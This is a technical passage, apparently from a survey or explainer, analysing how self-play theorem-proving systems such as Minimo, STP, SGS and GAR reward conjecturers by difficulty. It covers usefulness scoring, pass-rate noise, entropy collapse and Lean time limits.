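Without relabelling, the conjecturer collapsed to easy statements, mostly versions of 0 = 0 with assumptions the proof never used, such as "if a = 1, then 0 = 0". With relabelling, the conjectures stayed difficult even as the prover improved. Both versions used the same 10% and 50% cutoffs, so the labels alone didn't prevent the collapse.

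The relative cutoff probably explains part of this. When nearly every proved statement is a version of 0 = 0, the training code still labels the least likely tenth of the proofs as hard. An unused assumption gives the prover another irrelevant thing to try, which can make the one-step proof slightly less likely. The conjecturer would then learn that a hard statement is 0 = 0 with more assumptions. Relabelling breaks this pattern by adding theorems from elsewhere in the search trees.

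The exercises also made Minimo better at proving human-written theorems that it hadn't trained on, including propositional logic problems from a textbook by the logician Stephen Kleene.

The proofs of Minimo's own conjectures grew longer during training, but Poesia and colleagues acknowledge that harder conjectures were mostly just longer ones. In group theory, for example, proving x·e = x takes one step because e is the identity. Proving (x·e)·e = x takes two, and every further e adds another. Each step lowers the proof's log-likelihood unless the prover is certain of it, so the measured difficulty rises with complexity that no mathematician would care about. More training would make each step more predictable, but the conjecturer could offset this by adding more steps.

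Chen and Li describe a tendency towards artificially complex theorems in later self-play systems too, so the problem isn't specific to log-likelihood. In SGS, these theorems were long statements joined by "or".

### Scoring a theorem by what it helps to prove

Some of Minimo's successors address this by changing what they measure. A theorem like ((x·e)·e)·e = x may be difficult for a weak prover, but it is unlikely to help prove anything else. *Usefulness-Driven Learning of Formal Mathematics* (Kasriel, Lu and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea in Minimo's training loop with a method called UseFor, which scores a theorem by whether later proofs reuse it and how much it raises the likelihood of those proofs.

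Minimo scores a theorem by the likelihood of its own proof, while UseFor's second criterion compares the likelihood of other proofs with and without the theorem available. If a proof's probability rises from 0.001 to 0.05 when the prover can cite a lemma, the lemma is useful, even if it was easy to prove. Padding a statement with unused assumptions no longer helps by itself, since a padded lemma is usually harder to apply.

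Kasriel and colleagues tested UseFor in Minimo's three domains and report that it produced many useful theorems. They measured usefulness by how often proofs used the theorems as lemmas, which is close to what the method selects for, and by a language model's assessment. Neither measure establishes that the lemmas would help a different prover.

Ota, Osa and Harada (2026), in *Self-Supervised Theorem Discovery in a Formal Axiomatic System*, tested this directly. Their agent works in a version of propositional logic with three axioms and one rule of inference, and it has no conjecturer. It begins with random sequences of steps and saves every theorem it reaches. It then picks saved theorems as goals, and each search adds more theorems to the collection, even if it misses its goal. Hindsight relabelling, which supplemented the conjecturer in Minimo, supplies all the goals here.

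After each stage of training, the agent chooses some of these theorems to keep as lemmas. It first discards any theorem that is a special case of another. For example, (A → B) → (A → B) is A → A with A → B substituted for A. It then ranks the rest by how rarely it manages to prove them again. If it has tried to prove a theorem n times and succeeded m times, it estimates its success rate as

p̂ = (m + 1) / (n + 2)

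and keeps the theorems with the lowest values. This looks like the reward for failure that favours false statements, but it is safe here because the agent already has a proof of every candidate. The added constants stop a theorem from going straight to the top after one or two failures. With two failures in two attempts, p̂ is 0.25, while 50 failures in 50 attempts give about 0.02.

Using a lemma takes one step, however long its proof was, which matters because each search lasts at most seven steps and proving even A → A from the axioms takes five. The agent kept 38 lemmas over the whole run and discovered tens of thousands of theorems, including 30% of a set of 30 problems that Poesia and colleagues had taken from Kleene's textbook. GPT-5, a 2025 language model from OpenAI, solved about 23% of the set with one attempt per problem at its highest reasoning setting.

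When Ota and colleagues added the 38 lemmas to the prompt, GPT-5 and the older GPT-4o both solved more of the problems. This is stronger evidence that the lemmas are useful than a language model's opinion, though the test was small. The test also only compared prompts with the lemmas to prompts without any, so it doesn't show that choosing the theorems that are hardest to re-prove works better than choosing them another way.

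One of the lemmas complicates the case against unused assumptions. The second axiom of the system is

(A → (B → C)) → ((A → B) → (A → C))

and the agent kept the theorem

(A → (B → C)) → (D → ((A → B) → (A → C)))

which is the same axiom with an irrelevant assumption D inserted. By the standards of ordinary mathematics, this is padding. But GPT-5 used it in a proof of A → (¬A → B), a problem that it had failed to solve without the lemmas. In a system with so few rules, adding an assumption takes work, and a lemma that has already done it can save steps. A filter that removed every theorem with an unused assumption would have discarded this one.

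Finding and storing lemmas also uses computation that could go towards more proof attempts. *LLM Library Learning Fails* (2025) examined LEGO-Prover, an earlier system that builds a library of lemmas for Isabelle, and found that it did no better than repeatedly prompting the language model once the computing budget was taken into account. LEGO-Prover isn't a self-play system, but the same comparison would be a fair test for UseFor.

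### Usefulness and interest

Other researchers want AI systems to find mathematics that people would consider worth knowing, a broader goal than training a better prover. Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics*, name Minimo as an inspiration and suggest valuing a theorem by how much it shortens the whole body of existing proofs. Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation*, had a language model write small programs that score mathematical concepts, then kept and refined the programs that led to the most discoveries. Their system can introduce new definitions, which Minimo can't. It made more discoveries in number theory and finite fields with the learned scoring programs than with hand-written ones. However, a discovery counted only if it appeared on a list of well-known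 concepts, so the target still depended on human judgement.

Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, checked several such measures against mathematicians' choices by trying to predict which Mathlib theorems contributors had marked as main results, put on lists of important theorems, or named. Gangloff groups Minimo and STP together as systems with a single criterion, that a statement be barely provable, but didn't test a prover's success rate as a feature.

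How often later proofs used a theorem only weakly predicted whether mathematicians had singled it out. Given one theorem they had singled out and one they hadn't, this measure ranked the first higher in 58% to 63% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. A combination of features available as soon as someone proves the theorem did so in 78% to 83% of cases, and adding later use barely changed that. A lemma can therefore be useful to a prover even if mathematicians wouldn't highlight it.

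In Gangloff's results, mathematicians tended to single out theorems whose proofs were long *relative to their statements*. Choosing by the ratio of proof length to statement length alone gave the right theorem in 67% to 69% of cases. Minimo's log-likelihood also depends on proof length but ignores statement length, so a conjecturer can get the label "hard" by lengthening both the statement and its proof.

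## How the target moves as the prover improves

As the prover learns, a statement's pass rate changes, and its reward changes with it. If the conjecturer is rewarded for provability, the reward for a statement rises as the prover gets better at proving it. Under a difficulty band, the reward eventually drops to zero, and the conjecturer has to write harder statements to keep being rewarded.

### A model with three templates

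Suppose a conjecturer generates statements from only three templates. One produces trivial statements such as 17 + 18 = 35, one produces statements that the prover proves in a fifth of its attempts, and one produces false statements. At the start, 90% of the conjecturer's output is trivial.

After each round, each template's share of the output becomes its old share times its expected reward, divided by the total of these products so that the shares add up to 100%. This update is a crude version of reinforcement learning.

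Under a reward for provability, the expected reward is simply the true pass rate p. Under STP's window, it is the probability that between 1 and 8 of the prover's 32 attempts succeed. For the middle template, that is

Σ C(32, k) · 0.2ᵏ · 0.8³²⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.82, summing over k = 1 to 8

where C(32, k) is the number of ways to choose which k attempts succeed. The result is below 1 mainly because the prover sometimes gets lucky and succeeds more than 8 times. One update then has these effects:

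| Template | True pass rate | Share before | Provability: expected reward | Provability: share after | Window: expected reward | Window: share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 1 | 90% | 1 | 98.9% | 0 | 0% |
| Middle | 0.2 | 5% | 0.2 | 1.1% | 0.82 | 100% |
| False | 0 | 5% | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |

The provability reward eliminates the false statements, but each further update cuts the middle template's share to about a fifth of what it was. The high starting share of trivial statements doesn't cause this decline. If the conjecturer began with 99% middle statements and 1% trivial ones, more than half of its output would be trivial after three updates.

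The window moves all of the output to the middle template in a single step. Real training shifts a conjecturer's output in the same direction, but much more gradually.

### When the prover learns the middle template

As the prover trains on its accepted proofs of middle statements, its pass rate on them rises. The expected reward for these statements under the window falls from 0.82 at a pass rate of 0.2 to 0.34 at 0.3, 0.06 at 0.4 and 0.004 at 0.5.

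A falling reward only redirects the conjecturer if something else pays better. In this model, a template with no competitors keeps 100% of the output however little it earns, because the update divides by the total. So suppose the conjecturer occasionally writes a harder variation on the middle template, which makes up 1% of its output and has a pass rate of 0.1. Its expected reward is 0.96. The effect of one update depends on how well the prover has learned the middle template:

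| Pass rate on the middle template | Its expected reward | Harder variation's share after one update, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.82 | 1.2% |
| 0.3 | 0.34 | 2.7% |
| 0.4 | 0.06 | 14% |
| 0.5 | 0.004 | 74% |

The variation gains almost nothing while the middle template is still hard, but it takes over once the prover has half learned that template. The prover then learns the variation too, and the process can repeat with something harder. Nobody has to adjust the window, because its edges are pass rates and the prover's progress changes which statements fall between them.

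The process depends on the model's assumptions that some of the conjecturer's statements earn a reward from the start, that the prover learns from those statements, and that a harder statement is available that the prover can sometimes prove.

### Starting with something in the band

If the middle template's initial share were 0%, no statement would earn a reward under the window, and the conjecturer would have nothing to learn from. A very small share is nearly as bad. If one statement in 10,000 came from the middle template and the conjecturer wrote 1,000 per round, only about one round in 13 would produce a statement in the window.

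The main systems avoid this by starting with a conjecturer that already writes reasonable statements. Before self-play begins, Dong and Ma fine-tune STP's model on examples from libraries of human-written proofs. Each example contains a lemma and two theorems from the same file whose proofs both use it. The model learns to write the second theorem when given the lemma and the first theorem with its proof. SGS instead prompts a model already trained for Lean. At first, only 51.5% of the conjecturer's outputs were formatted so that the code could extract a statement, but Bailey and colleagues considered that acceptable because training would raise the rate. Minimo, which starts from random parameters, needed hindsight relabelling to supply provable examples.

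The benefit of a conjecturer that keeps producing provable statements is clearest in STP's Isabelle run. At one checkpoint, the system had proved 11.4% of the dataset, and 131 of 2.5 million attempts on the unproved statements were correct, but the prover proved at least 47% of the conjectures.

Those figures can't be compared directly, since 131 is a number of proofs and 47% is a share of statements. Even if all 131 proofs were of different statements, the prover would have proved only 0.17% of the remaining dataset. A conjecture was therefore at least 280 times as likely as a remaining dataset statement to yield a proof to train on.

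Some of that gap is inevitable, because the remaining dataset statements are those that every earlier attempt failed to prove, and many are probably unprovable. The 47% also includes conjectures that were too easy to fall within the difficulty window. Still, the comparison explains why expert iteration had stalled while STP hadn't. Dong and Ma report that fine-tuning on the few correct proofs of dataset statements had almost no effect.

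### Whether the prover keeps up

The band moves only if the prover learns. If the middle template's pass rate stayed at 0.2, the conjecturer could keep earning the same reward for the same kind of statement.

Wang and colleagues tested this in GAR by comparing two provers on statements from successive rounds. The base prover was Goedel-Prover-V2-8B, an existing Lean model, which stayed fixed. The other started as the same model but trained along with the conjecturer. In each round, they picked 50 of the conjecturer's statements at random, had each prover attempt 16 proofs of each one, and calculated the percentage that were correct.

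| Batch | Base prover | Prover trained up to that round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.16% | 29.16% |
| 2 | 16.50% | 23.71% |
| 3 | 11.58% | 20.53% |
| 4 | 7.61% | 20.08% |
| 5 | 7.69% | 21.79% |

With only 50 statements per batch, differences of a few percentage points could be due to chance. The base prover's overall fall is much larger, and since the base prover never changed, the statements must have become harder for it.

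An increase in false statements could explain part of the fall in success rate, because each unprovable statement adds 16 failures to the average, but not all of it. The trained prover succeeded nearly three times as often as the base prover on the last batch, so many of the base prover's failures were on statements that had proofs.

The trained prover's success rate levelled off near 20%, so the statements became harder at about the same pace as it improved. GAR's reward of 1 − s increases as the success rate s falls, as long as at least one proof succeeds, so 20% isn't a set target. Five rounds are too few to tell where the rate would settle.

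A prover can also forget. Dong and Ma found that STP's model could lose some early proof skills after many rounds, because it trained only on proofs from the last three rounds. They periodically retrained it from its original starting point on all the correct proofs so far. In the three-template model, forgetting would return the middle template to the window, and the conjecturer would be rewarded for it again. That could help the prover relearn the skill, but the prover and conjecturer could also cycle between the same few templates without making progress. In SGS, pass@8 on the target problems rose steadily during training, which is evidence against widespread forgetting.

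### Freezing the conjecturer

Another way to test the mechanism is to train the prover while keeping the conjecturer fixed. The prover should then learn to prove the statements within its range and run out of useful new ones.

Bailey and colleagues found this pattern in SGS. With a frozen conjecturer, the number of new statements useful for training the prover fell over time, and the system became increasingly like ordinary training on the target problems. Part of the decline occurs because the SGS conjecturer writes one statement per *unsolved* target, and fewer targets remain unsolved over time. But the same reduction occurs with a trained conjecturer, and training the conjecturer still led to a higher cumulative solve rate, the share of target problems that the prover has proved at least once.

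The frozen conjecturer still did better than no conjecturer, so a fixed supply of exercises can help for a while. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof uses a fixed language model as its conjecturer when it trains on variations of a particular problem.

In GAR, freezing the conjecturer removed the whole benefit. After three rounds, with 32 attempts per problem, the prover solved 77.87% of MiniF2F-Test, a set of 244 mostly competition-style problems. The base prover had the same score. With a trained conjecturer, the prover reached 80.33%. The difference is six problems, so it supports the SGS result but isn't strong evidence by itself.

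*CompassPlay* reports a more mixed result for AZR, the self-play system for programming tasks. Training the task-writing role with AZR's usual reward gave an average accuracy of 56.9% on coding tests, compared with 55.0% when only the solving role was trained. On mathematics tests, the averages were 47.7% and 48.0%. The solver-only version had just one run, and its task writer wasn't fully frozen, because training the model to solve tasks also changed the tasks it wrote. But the comparison suggests that harder tasks don't automatically improve performance on other kinds of task.

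### Entropy collapse

A prover can improve in a way that leaves almost no conjectures in the difficulty band. *Entropy* measures how much a model's outputs vary between attempts, and *entropy collapse* is the loss of that variety during reinforcement learning.

Suppose a prover uses method X in half of its attempts and method Y in the other half. Method X works on five of ten statements and method Y works on the other five, so every statement has a pass rate of 0.5. If training makes the prover use X every time, five statements will have a pass rate of 1 and five will have a pass rate of 0. The average pass rate will still be 0.5, but every difficulty-band reward will be zero.

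Bailey and colleagues saw this happen when they changed how SGS trains its prover. The usual method, which they call REINFORCE½, trains only on correct proofs that pass SGS's filter for easy statements. They replaced it with CISPO, which had given the best long-run accuracy in an earlier comparison. Like GRPO, CISPO scores each attempt by its difference from the average result for the same statement, divided by the standard deviation.

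With CISPO, the prover's entropy fell rapidly and pass rates clustered at 0 and 1, so the conjecturer received too little reward to learn. Bailey and colleagues estimated the cumulative solve rate that each run was approaching, and found that it was essentially the same for CISPO with and without a conjecturer. With REINFORCE½, entropy stayed stable and the conjecturer learned to write statements with a range of pass rates.

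CISPO's scores suggest one possible reason. If 7 of 8 attempts succeed, each correct proof scores about +0.38 and the failed one about −2.65. CISPO therefore strongly discourages the prover's one unusual attempt on a statement it usually proves, whereas REINFORCE½ would discard that statement.

The conjecturer may also help prevent the collapse. When Bailey and colleagues trained with REINFORCE½ on the target problems alone, entropy still declined, though more slowly than with CISPO. They suggest that new statements from the conjecturer help keep the prover's attempts varied, which makes it easier for the conjecturer to earn rewards.

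This doesn't rule out methods like CISPO. Bailey and colleagues suggest adding a bonus for entropy or a penalty for moving too far from the original model. GAR's prover uses similar relative scores, but its training includes such a penalty and filters out easy statements. It trained for three to five rounds in the main experiments, compared with about 200 in SGS, so it may not have trained long enough for the problem to appear.

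### Reaching the next statement

The three-template model also assumed that the conjecturer could find a harder statement with a pass rate of 0.1. If the best available variation had a pass rate of 0.001 instead, the prover would have only about a 3% chance of proving it in 32 attempts. Even after the middle template's pass rate had reached 0.5, one update would raise the variation's share from 1% to about 8%, rather than to 74%. Progress therefore depends on the size of the gaps between statements the prover has learned and ones it could learn next.

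SGS provides indirect evidence that its conjecturer can find statements in those gaps. Bailey and colleagues looked at the last 300 target problems the system solved and at the statements the conjecturer had written for each. As the prover got closer to solving a target, more of the related statements became suitable for training. This would happen if the statements were stepping stones, but also if the prover was improving at the whole topic for another reason.

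Chen and Li ask how the arrangement of theorems affects self-play in general. They represent it as a *theorem graph*, in which each point is a theorem and an edge connects two theorems of similar difficulty. More precisely, let p_f(x) be the true pass rate of prover f on theorem x, and let θ be a fixed pass rate that counts as knowing a theorem. An edge between x and y requires

|p_f(x) − p_f(y)| ≤ θ/2, for every prover f in the class under consideration

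The class might be every prover that could result from training a certain kind of language model. An edge means only that neither theorem is much harder than the other for any of these provers; one need not follow from the other.

One of their examples uses a group in which every element is a power of a single element g. Each theorem says that a given element h equals gᶻ for some exponent z, and proving it means finding z. The theorems for h = g⁵ and h = g⁶ could be neighbours, because a prover can turn the second into the first by multiplying h by the inverse of g, find the exponent for the first, and add 1.

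In their model of self-play, the conjecturer just wanders around this graph:

1. Training starts with theorems whose proofs are already known.
2. The prover trains on a sample of the current theorems until it knows at least a fraction 1 − ε of them, meaning that its pass rate on each is at least θ.
3. The conjecturer replaces each theorem with a randomly chosen neighbour.
4. If the prover knew the original theorem, its pass rate on the neighbour is at least θ/2, so it can find a proof with a reasonable number of attempts. The system discards any neighbour with a lower pass rate.
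5. The remaining theorems become the training set for the next round.

This process has a lower edge, at θ/2, but no upper edge. The conjecturer also doesn't learn from rewards, so it has no incentive to move towards trivial theorems. The analysis shows when a prover that masters its current theorems can keep reaching new ones, but for these reasons it can't show that a difficulty band works.

### When the number of theorems grows exponentially

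The key condition is that no finite group of theorems is too isolated. If the conjecturer chooses among neighbours with equal probability, there must be a constant κ such that every finite set A of theorems satisfies

(total number of edges at each theorem in A, added up) ≤ κ · (number of edges leaving A)

An infinite tree in which every theorem has three neighbours meets this condition with κ = 3, because any set of n theorems has 3n edge ends and at least n + 2 edges leading out of it. An infinite line of theorems doesn't meet the condition for any fixed κ, because n consecutive theorems have 2n edge ends but only two edges leading out, however large n is.

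Chen and Li prove that if the graph is infinite, this condition holds and ε < 1/(2κ²), then the number of theorems the prover knows after t rounds is at least

C · ((1 − ε) / (1 − 1/(2κ²)))²ᵗ

where C depends on the starting theorems but not on t. The guarantee holds with high probability as long as training rarely fails. Because ε is below 1/(2κ²), the fraction is greater than 1, and the lower bound grows exponentially.

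For the tree, 1/(2κ²) is about 0.056, so the prover must be able to prove more than 94.4% of each round's theorems. If it can prove 99% of them, the bound grows by about 10% per round and doubles roughly every seven rounds. A poorly connected graph has a larger κ, which slows growth and raises the required percentage. With κ = 10, the prover would need to be able to prove more than 99.5% of the theorems.

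The assumption about training is also demanding, because the number of examples needed in step 2 doesn't increase from round to round even as the theorems spread over more of the graph. A real model of fixed size might need more examples as the material becomes more varied, or run out of capacity. Chen and Li also note that their conjecturer doesn't adapt to the current prover and can't combine two theorems, such as X → Y and Y → Z, to suggest X → Z.

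### More theorems without more variety

Chen and Li use an example to illustrate the difference between knowing more theorems and knowing more kinds of mathematics. Two provers each know six theorems on a graph that has two clusters with few links between them. One prover's theorems are all in the same cluster, while the other's are spread over both.

A difficulty band can't distinguish these cases because it scores each statement separately. The three-template model ended up with a single template for the same reason. Dong and Ma saw a version of this in early STP runs, when most of the conjectures became algebraic manipulations even when the seed statements included topics like number theory.

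Chen and Li measure variety by counting the theorems within τ steps of one the prover knows. They interpret these as theorems it could prove by reducing them to a known theorem in at most τ steps. The prover whose theorems are spread over both clusters has more theorems within τ steps, so it scores higher.

That count is hard to optimise directly, so they also define a measure for the theorems used in training. Start with a theorem drawn from the training distribution D and take τ random steps through the graph. If q(x) is the probability of ending at theorem x, and π(x) is the fraction of time that a very long random walk spends there, the diversity of D is

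Div(D) = 1 / Σ q(x)² / π(x), summing over all theorems x

On a finite graph of N theorems where each has the same number of neighbours, π(x) is 1/N. If the τ steps end with equal probability on any of m theorems, the formula gives m/N, the fraction of the graph within range. A distribution scores 0.5 if it stays in one of two equal clusters and 1 if it covers both. Chen and Li prove that if the score is high and the prover has learned most of its training distribution, a large number of theorems are within τ steps.

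On a well-connected graph, the number and variety of known theorems grow together, because every group of theorems has many links to theorems outside it. When the graph has dense clusters with few links between them, the number grows faster than the variety, because a random conjecturer spends most of its time on close relatives of what the prover already knows.

Chen and Li's improved conjecturer chooses each theorem's neighbours in proportions that maximise the diversity score, which favours links to other clusters. They analyse it on a regular graph of fully connected clusters. If each cluster has 1,000 theorems and each theorem has four links to other clusters, the improved conjecturer leaves the cluster on about 80% of steps, compared with about 0.4% for a random walk.

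This is a mathematical result about an idealised graph, and applying it to Lean would require a way to list a theorem's neighbours. The conjecturer would also need a way to identify which neighbours lead to unfamiliar mathematics, and pass rates can't provide one.

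## Errors from estimating success with few attempts

The measured pass rate s varies by luck around the true pass rate p. If each of the K attempts succeeds independently with probability p, the number of successes X follows a binomial distribution:

P(X = k) = C(K, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ᴷ⁻ᵏ

The average value of s is exactly p. Its standard deviation, the typical size of the error, is √(p(1 − p)/K). For a statement with p = 0.5, this is about 0.18 with SGS's 8 attempts, 0.13 with GAR's 16 and 0.09 with STP's 32.

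### Soft edges

STP's window admits a statement when 1 to 8 of 32 attempts succeed. The sum that gave the middle template's expected reward also gives the chance of this for any other p.

| True pass rate | Chance that STP's window admits the statement |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 0.01 | 27.5% |
| 0.05 | 81% |
| 0.12 | 97% |
| 0.25 | 59% |
| 0.3 | 34% |
| 0.5 | 0.35% |

The cutoff at 1/4 is sharp for the estimated success rate s but gradual for the true rate p. A statement with p = 0.3 is slightly too easy, yet it falls within the band about a third of the time. A statement with p = 0.5 does so only about once in 286 times.

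At the lower edge, the prover can prove a statement with p = 0.01, but all 32 attempts fail with probability 0.99³², or about 72.5%, so the window misses most such statements. The only errors at this edge are exclusions of provable statements, because a false statement has no proof to find. At the upper edge, chance can both admit easy statements and exclude suitable ones.

Every statement admitted to the window gets the same reward, but statements with p ≈ 0.12 are the most likely to be admitted. The conjecturer therefore receives slightly more reward on average for these statements than for others well inside the window.

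### Lucky easy statements

A small chance of admitting each easy statement can still add up if the conjecturer writes many of them. Suppose 90% of its statements have p = 0.5 and 10% have p = 0.1, and the window is again above 0 and up to 1/4. With K = 4, the window admits only statements with exactly one success:

- for p = 0.5, the chance is 4 × 0.5 × 0.5³ = 0.25
- for p = 0.1, the chance is 4 × 0.1 × 0.9³ ≈ 0.29

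Easy statements that get in make up 0.9 × 0.25 = 22.5% of everything the conjecturer wrote, and hard ones make up 0.1 × 0.29 = 2.9%. So 22.5 / (22.5 + 2.9), or about 89%, of the admitted statements are easy. The conjecturer's output was 90% easy to begin with, so the selection has achieved almost nothing. More attempts change this quickly:

| Attempts (K) | Successes allowed | Chance of admission, p = 0.5 | Chance of admission, p = 0.1 | Easy share of admitted statements |
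|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 25% | 29% | 89% |
| 8 | 1–2 | 14% | 53% | 70% |
| 16 | 1–4 | 3.8% | 80% | 30% |
| 32 | 1–8 | 0.35% | 96% | 3% |

The last column also depends on the starting mix. If 99% of the statements were easy, about 26% of those admitted at K = 32 would be easy. This problem comes from moderately easy statements rather than the most trivial ones, because a statement that the prover proves every time never has an unlucky failure. Even at p = 0.9, the chance of exactly one success in four attempts is only 0.36%.

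Selection also makes the measured rates misleading. In the K = 4 example, every admitted statement has a measured pass rate of s = 0.25, but their average true pass rate is about 0.45, so the prover would succeed nearly twice as often if it attempted them again.

### How the number of attempts sets the target

The ramp in GAR and SGS pays 1 − s, except that a statement with no successes earns 0 instead of 1. Its expected value is therefore the average of 1 − s, minus the probability that every attempt fails:

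expected reward = (1 − p) − (1 − p)ᴷ

The first term favours hard statements, and the second is the cost of the risk that the prover never proves them. Setting the derivative to zero gives K(1 − p)ᴷ⁻¹ = 1, so the expected reward is highest at

p = 1 − K^(−1/(K−1))

| Attempts (K) | Best-paying p | Expected reward there | Expected reward at p = 0.05 | Expected reward at p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
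| 8 | 0.26 | 0.65 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 0.17 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 32 | 0.11 | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.50 |

The number of attempts affects both how accurately success is measured and which statements the conjecturer should write. With 8 attempts, a statement that the prover proves half the time earns a higher reward on average than one it proves a twentieth of the time, but with 32 attempts the harder statement earns more.

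GAR makes 16 attempts, so its reward is highest at a pass rate of about 0.17. Its trained prover's success rate on new statements levelled off near 20%. The two figures could be close only by coincidence, because the second is an average over a mixture of statements that probably includes unprovable ones.

In SGS, the batch cut lowers the target further. With 8 attempts and no cut, the best-paying p is 0.26. If the easiest 30% of the batch are the statements with 3 or more successes, only those with 1 or 2 successes earn anything, and the expected reward becomes

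7p(1 − p)⁷ + 21p²(1 − p)⁶

which peaks at about p = 0.17. If the cut also removes statements with 2 successes, only the first term remains, and the peak is at 1/8. The conjecturer's target therefore gets harder as its batches do, apart from the effect of the Guide's quality score.

The hump-shaped reward s(1 − s), where s is the success rate measured over K attempts, has expected value (1 − 1/K) · p(1 − p), where p is the true success rate. A small K therefore lowers the expected reward but leaves its peak at p = 0.5.

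The ramp gives its largest reward for a single success, which is also the weakest evidence that a statement is within the prover's reach. With one success in 8 attempts, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true pass rate runs from 0.3% to 53%. If the true pass rate is 1/8, a second set of 8 attempts would all fail about 34% of the time, and the same statement would earn nothing.

### When luck misleads the conjecturer

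A conjecturer can't game the reward by exploiting this luck, because it writes a statement before the prover makes any attempts. It can influence p but not how a particular attempt turns out. In REINFORCE, luck makes each update less accurate, but the average update still points towards higher expected reward. If the conjecturer keeps writing a statement that once earned a reward by luck, further attempts will bring the statement's average reward back to the expected reward for its true pass rate.

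The change in the expected reward does not average out. The window with K = 4 gives an average reward of 0.25 for p = 0.5 and 0.29 for p = 0.1, so the reward would favor the second only slightly, even if the conjecturer had unlimited experience.

Fine-tuning on a single batch is different, because the conjecturer learns from the statements that happened to be admitted. Suppose a batch has five algebra statements and five number theory statements, all with p = 0.5, and the window again requires exactly one success in four attempts. There is a 36% chance that every admitted statement comes from the same topic. Fine-tuning would then teach the conjecturer to write more statements on that topic, although both topics were equally hard. Repeated passes over the batch would strengthen the effect, since they reuse the same results.

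A later batch can correct the mistake only if the conjecturer still writes statements on both topics. Large batches make such mistakes rarer. STP generated 3.6 million conjectures over 48 rounds in its Lean run, or about 75,000 per round, so a common topic is unlikely to disappear by chance. A kind of statement that appears only a few times per round is more likely to.

### Tasks with unpredictable answers

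The randomness discussed so far comes from the prover, but the environment that checks the answers can add its own. Self-play on programming tasks shows how damaging that can be. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter language model both to write small Python programs and to predict what they print. The task writer's reward was 1 minus the solver's success rate over 8 attempts. In one set of runs, a filter admitted a program to the training data only if it ran successfully and produced the same output twice. In another set, the training code admitted every response it could parse.

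With the filter and the solver rewarded for matching the program's real output, accuracy on held-out prediction tasks rose from about 14% to 71%. Without the filter, it fell to 0.2%. The task writer had begun writing programs whose output depended on factors such as Python's randomised ordering of some collections, the display of decimal numbers, or side effects. The recorded output was then only one of several possible answers, so the solver's reward no longer indicated whether it had understood the program.

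The reward made this worse because, as Pu and colleagues define it, it rewards failure with no lower limit on the solver's success rate. But a difficulty band wouldn't have solved the problem. If a program prints a random whole number from 1 to 4 and the solver guesses at random, the solver will be right a quarter of the time. That rate falls within STP's window, and it would stay there however long the solver trained, because training can't make the output easier to predict.

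The filter was also imperfect, since a program that prints one of two equally likely values passes the two-run check half the time. Pu and colleagues tested weaker filters by admitting a fraction of the programs that failed the check, in a version where the solver was rewarded for agreeing with its own other answers. Accuracy was 67.4% with no failed programs admitted, 65.1% with 20% of them admitted, and 0.4% with 40%. The exact threshold at which accuracy collapses is uncertain. Admitting 5% from the start barely reduced accuracy, but in another run that switched to 5% after 150 steps, accuracy at step 500 was 48%, compared with 69% under the strict filter.

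To test whether unpredictable outputs caused the collapse, Pu and colleagues repeated the experiment in a tiny language with 15 operators, where every valid program produces exactly one whole number. This deterministic environment kept solvers rewarded for the correct output from collapsing without the filter, but they didn't clearly improve either. Their accuracy was 50% or 58%, depending on the task writer's reward, compared with about 53% before training. Solvers rewarded only for agreeing with themselves still collapsed, to 38% and 18%, because they could settle on the same wrong answer.

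In Lean, as in the tiny language, the conjecturer supplies a statement rather than a recorded answer that could be wrong, and whether a given proof is valid doesn't depend on chance. Xin, Schneidman and colleagues (2026), in *AXLE*, ran 5,000 proofs through three different systems for using Lean, and all three returned the same result for every proof. When they overloaded one system until the median check took about 4.5 times as long, the numbers of accepted, rejected and timed-out proofs stayed the same.

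Most of those proofs took seconds to check, and only 5 of the 5,000 reached the 150-second limit. The results therefore show that Lean is repeatable when proofs finish well within the limit, but they are weaker evidence for proofs that come close to it.

### Proofs near the time limit

STP and SGS both stop checking a Lean proof after 200 seconds, and STP also imposes a 15-gigabyte memory limit. A valid proof that needs more time counts as a failure. If a valid proof takes close to 200 seconds to check, the verdict may depend on how busy the computer is.

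*Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs* (Milikic, Bamas and colleagues, 2026) reports how many valid proofs a time limit excluded during the training of an 8-billion-parameter prover. Of 24,576 attempts, 870 (3.5%) ran out of time at 60 seconds. On a second check with a limit of 600 seconds, 797 of the 870 finished, and 463 of those were valid.

Those 463 proofs are about 3% of the valid proofs in the sample, so the average effect on pass rates was small. But slow proofs probably aren't spread evenly across statements. If half of the valid proofs of one statement run out of time, its measured pass rate falls by half, and the statement looks harder than it is. More attempts wouldn't correct this, because they would have the same time limit.

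The conjecturer can also influence this error, unlike the luck of the prover's samples. For a statement with large numbers or many cases, the prover might write a valid proof every time but only a quarter of the checks might finish. The pass rate would then be 0.25, and STP's window would admit the statement 59% of the time. The prover could learn to write proofs that Lean checks faster, but it can already prove the statement. Such a statement is the closest equivalent in Lean to a program with an unpredictable output.

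STP's prover training includes a partial safeguard. Dong and Ma weight each accepted Lean proof by exp(−0.01T), where T is the time taken to check it. If T is in seconds, a proof that takes 200 seconds to check counts for about 14% as much as one checked instantly. They introduced the weighting because checking had been taking twice as long as generating the proofs, but it also trains the prover to avoid proofs that take close to the time limit to check.

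A shorter limit saves time but causes more false failures. When Milikic and colleagues reduced their limit from 60 to 13 seconds, the trained prover's success rate with a single attempt was 59.8% instead of 62.4%. Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, trained the final STP model further with limits of 5, 10, 15 and 30 seconds. The 5-second limit gave the worst results, because even fairly simple proofs often exceeded it. Limits of 10 and 15 seconds sometimes did better than 30, which Kim and Yun attribute to a bias towards short, efficient proofs. A shorter limit can therefore help the prover while distorting the conjecturer's measure of difficulty.

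Lean can also limit work by counting *heartbeats*, which Lean FRO defines as small memory allocations. The count varies less between computers than running time does, so whether a proof passes depends less on the hardware. Valid proofs that exceed the limit still count as failures, but more consistently across computers.

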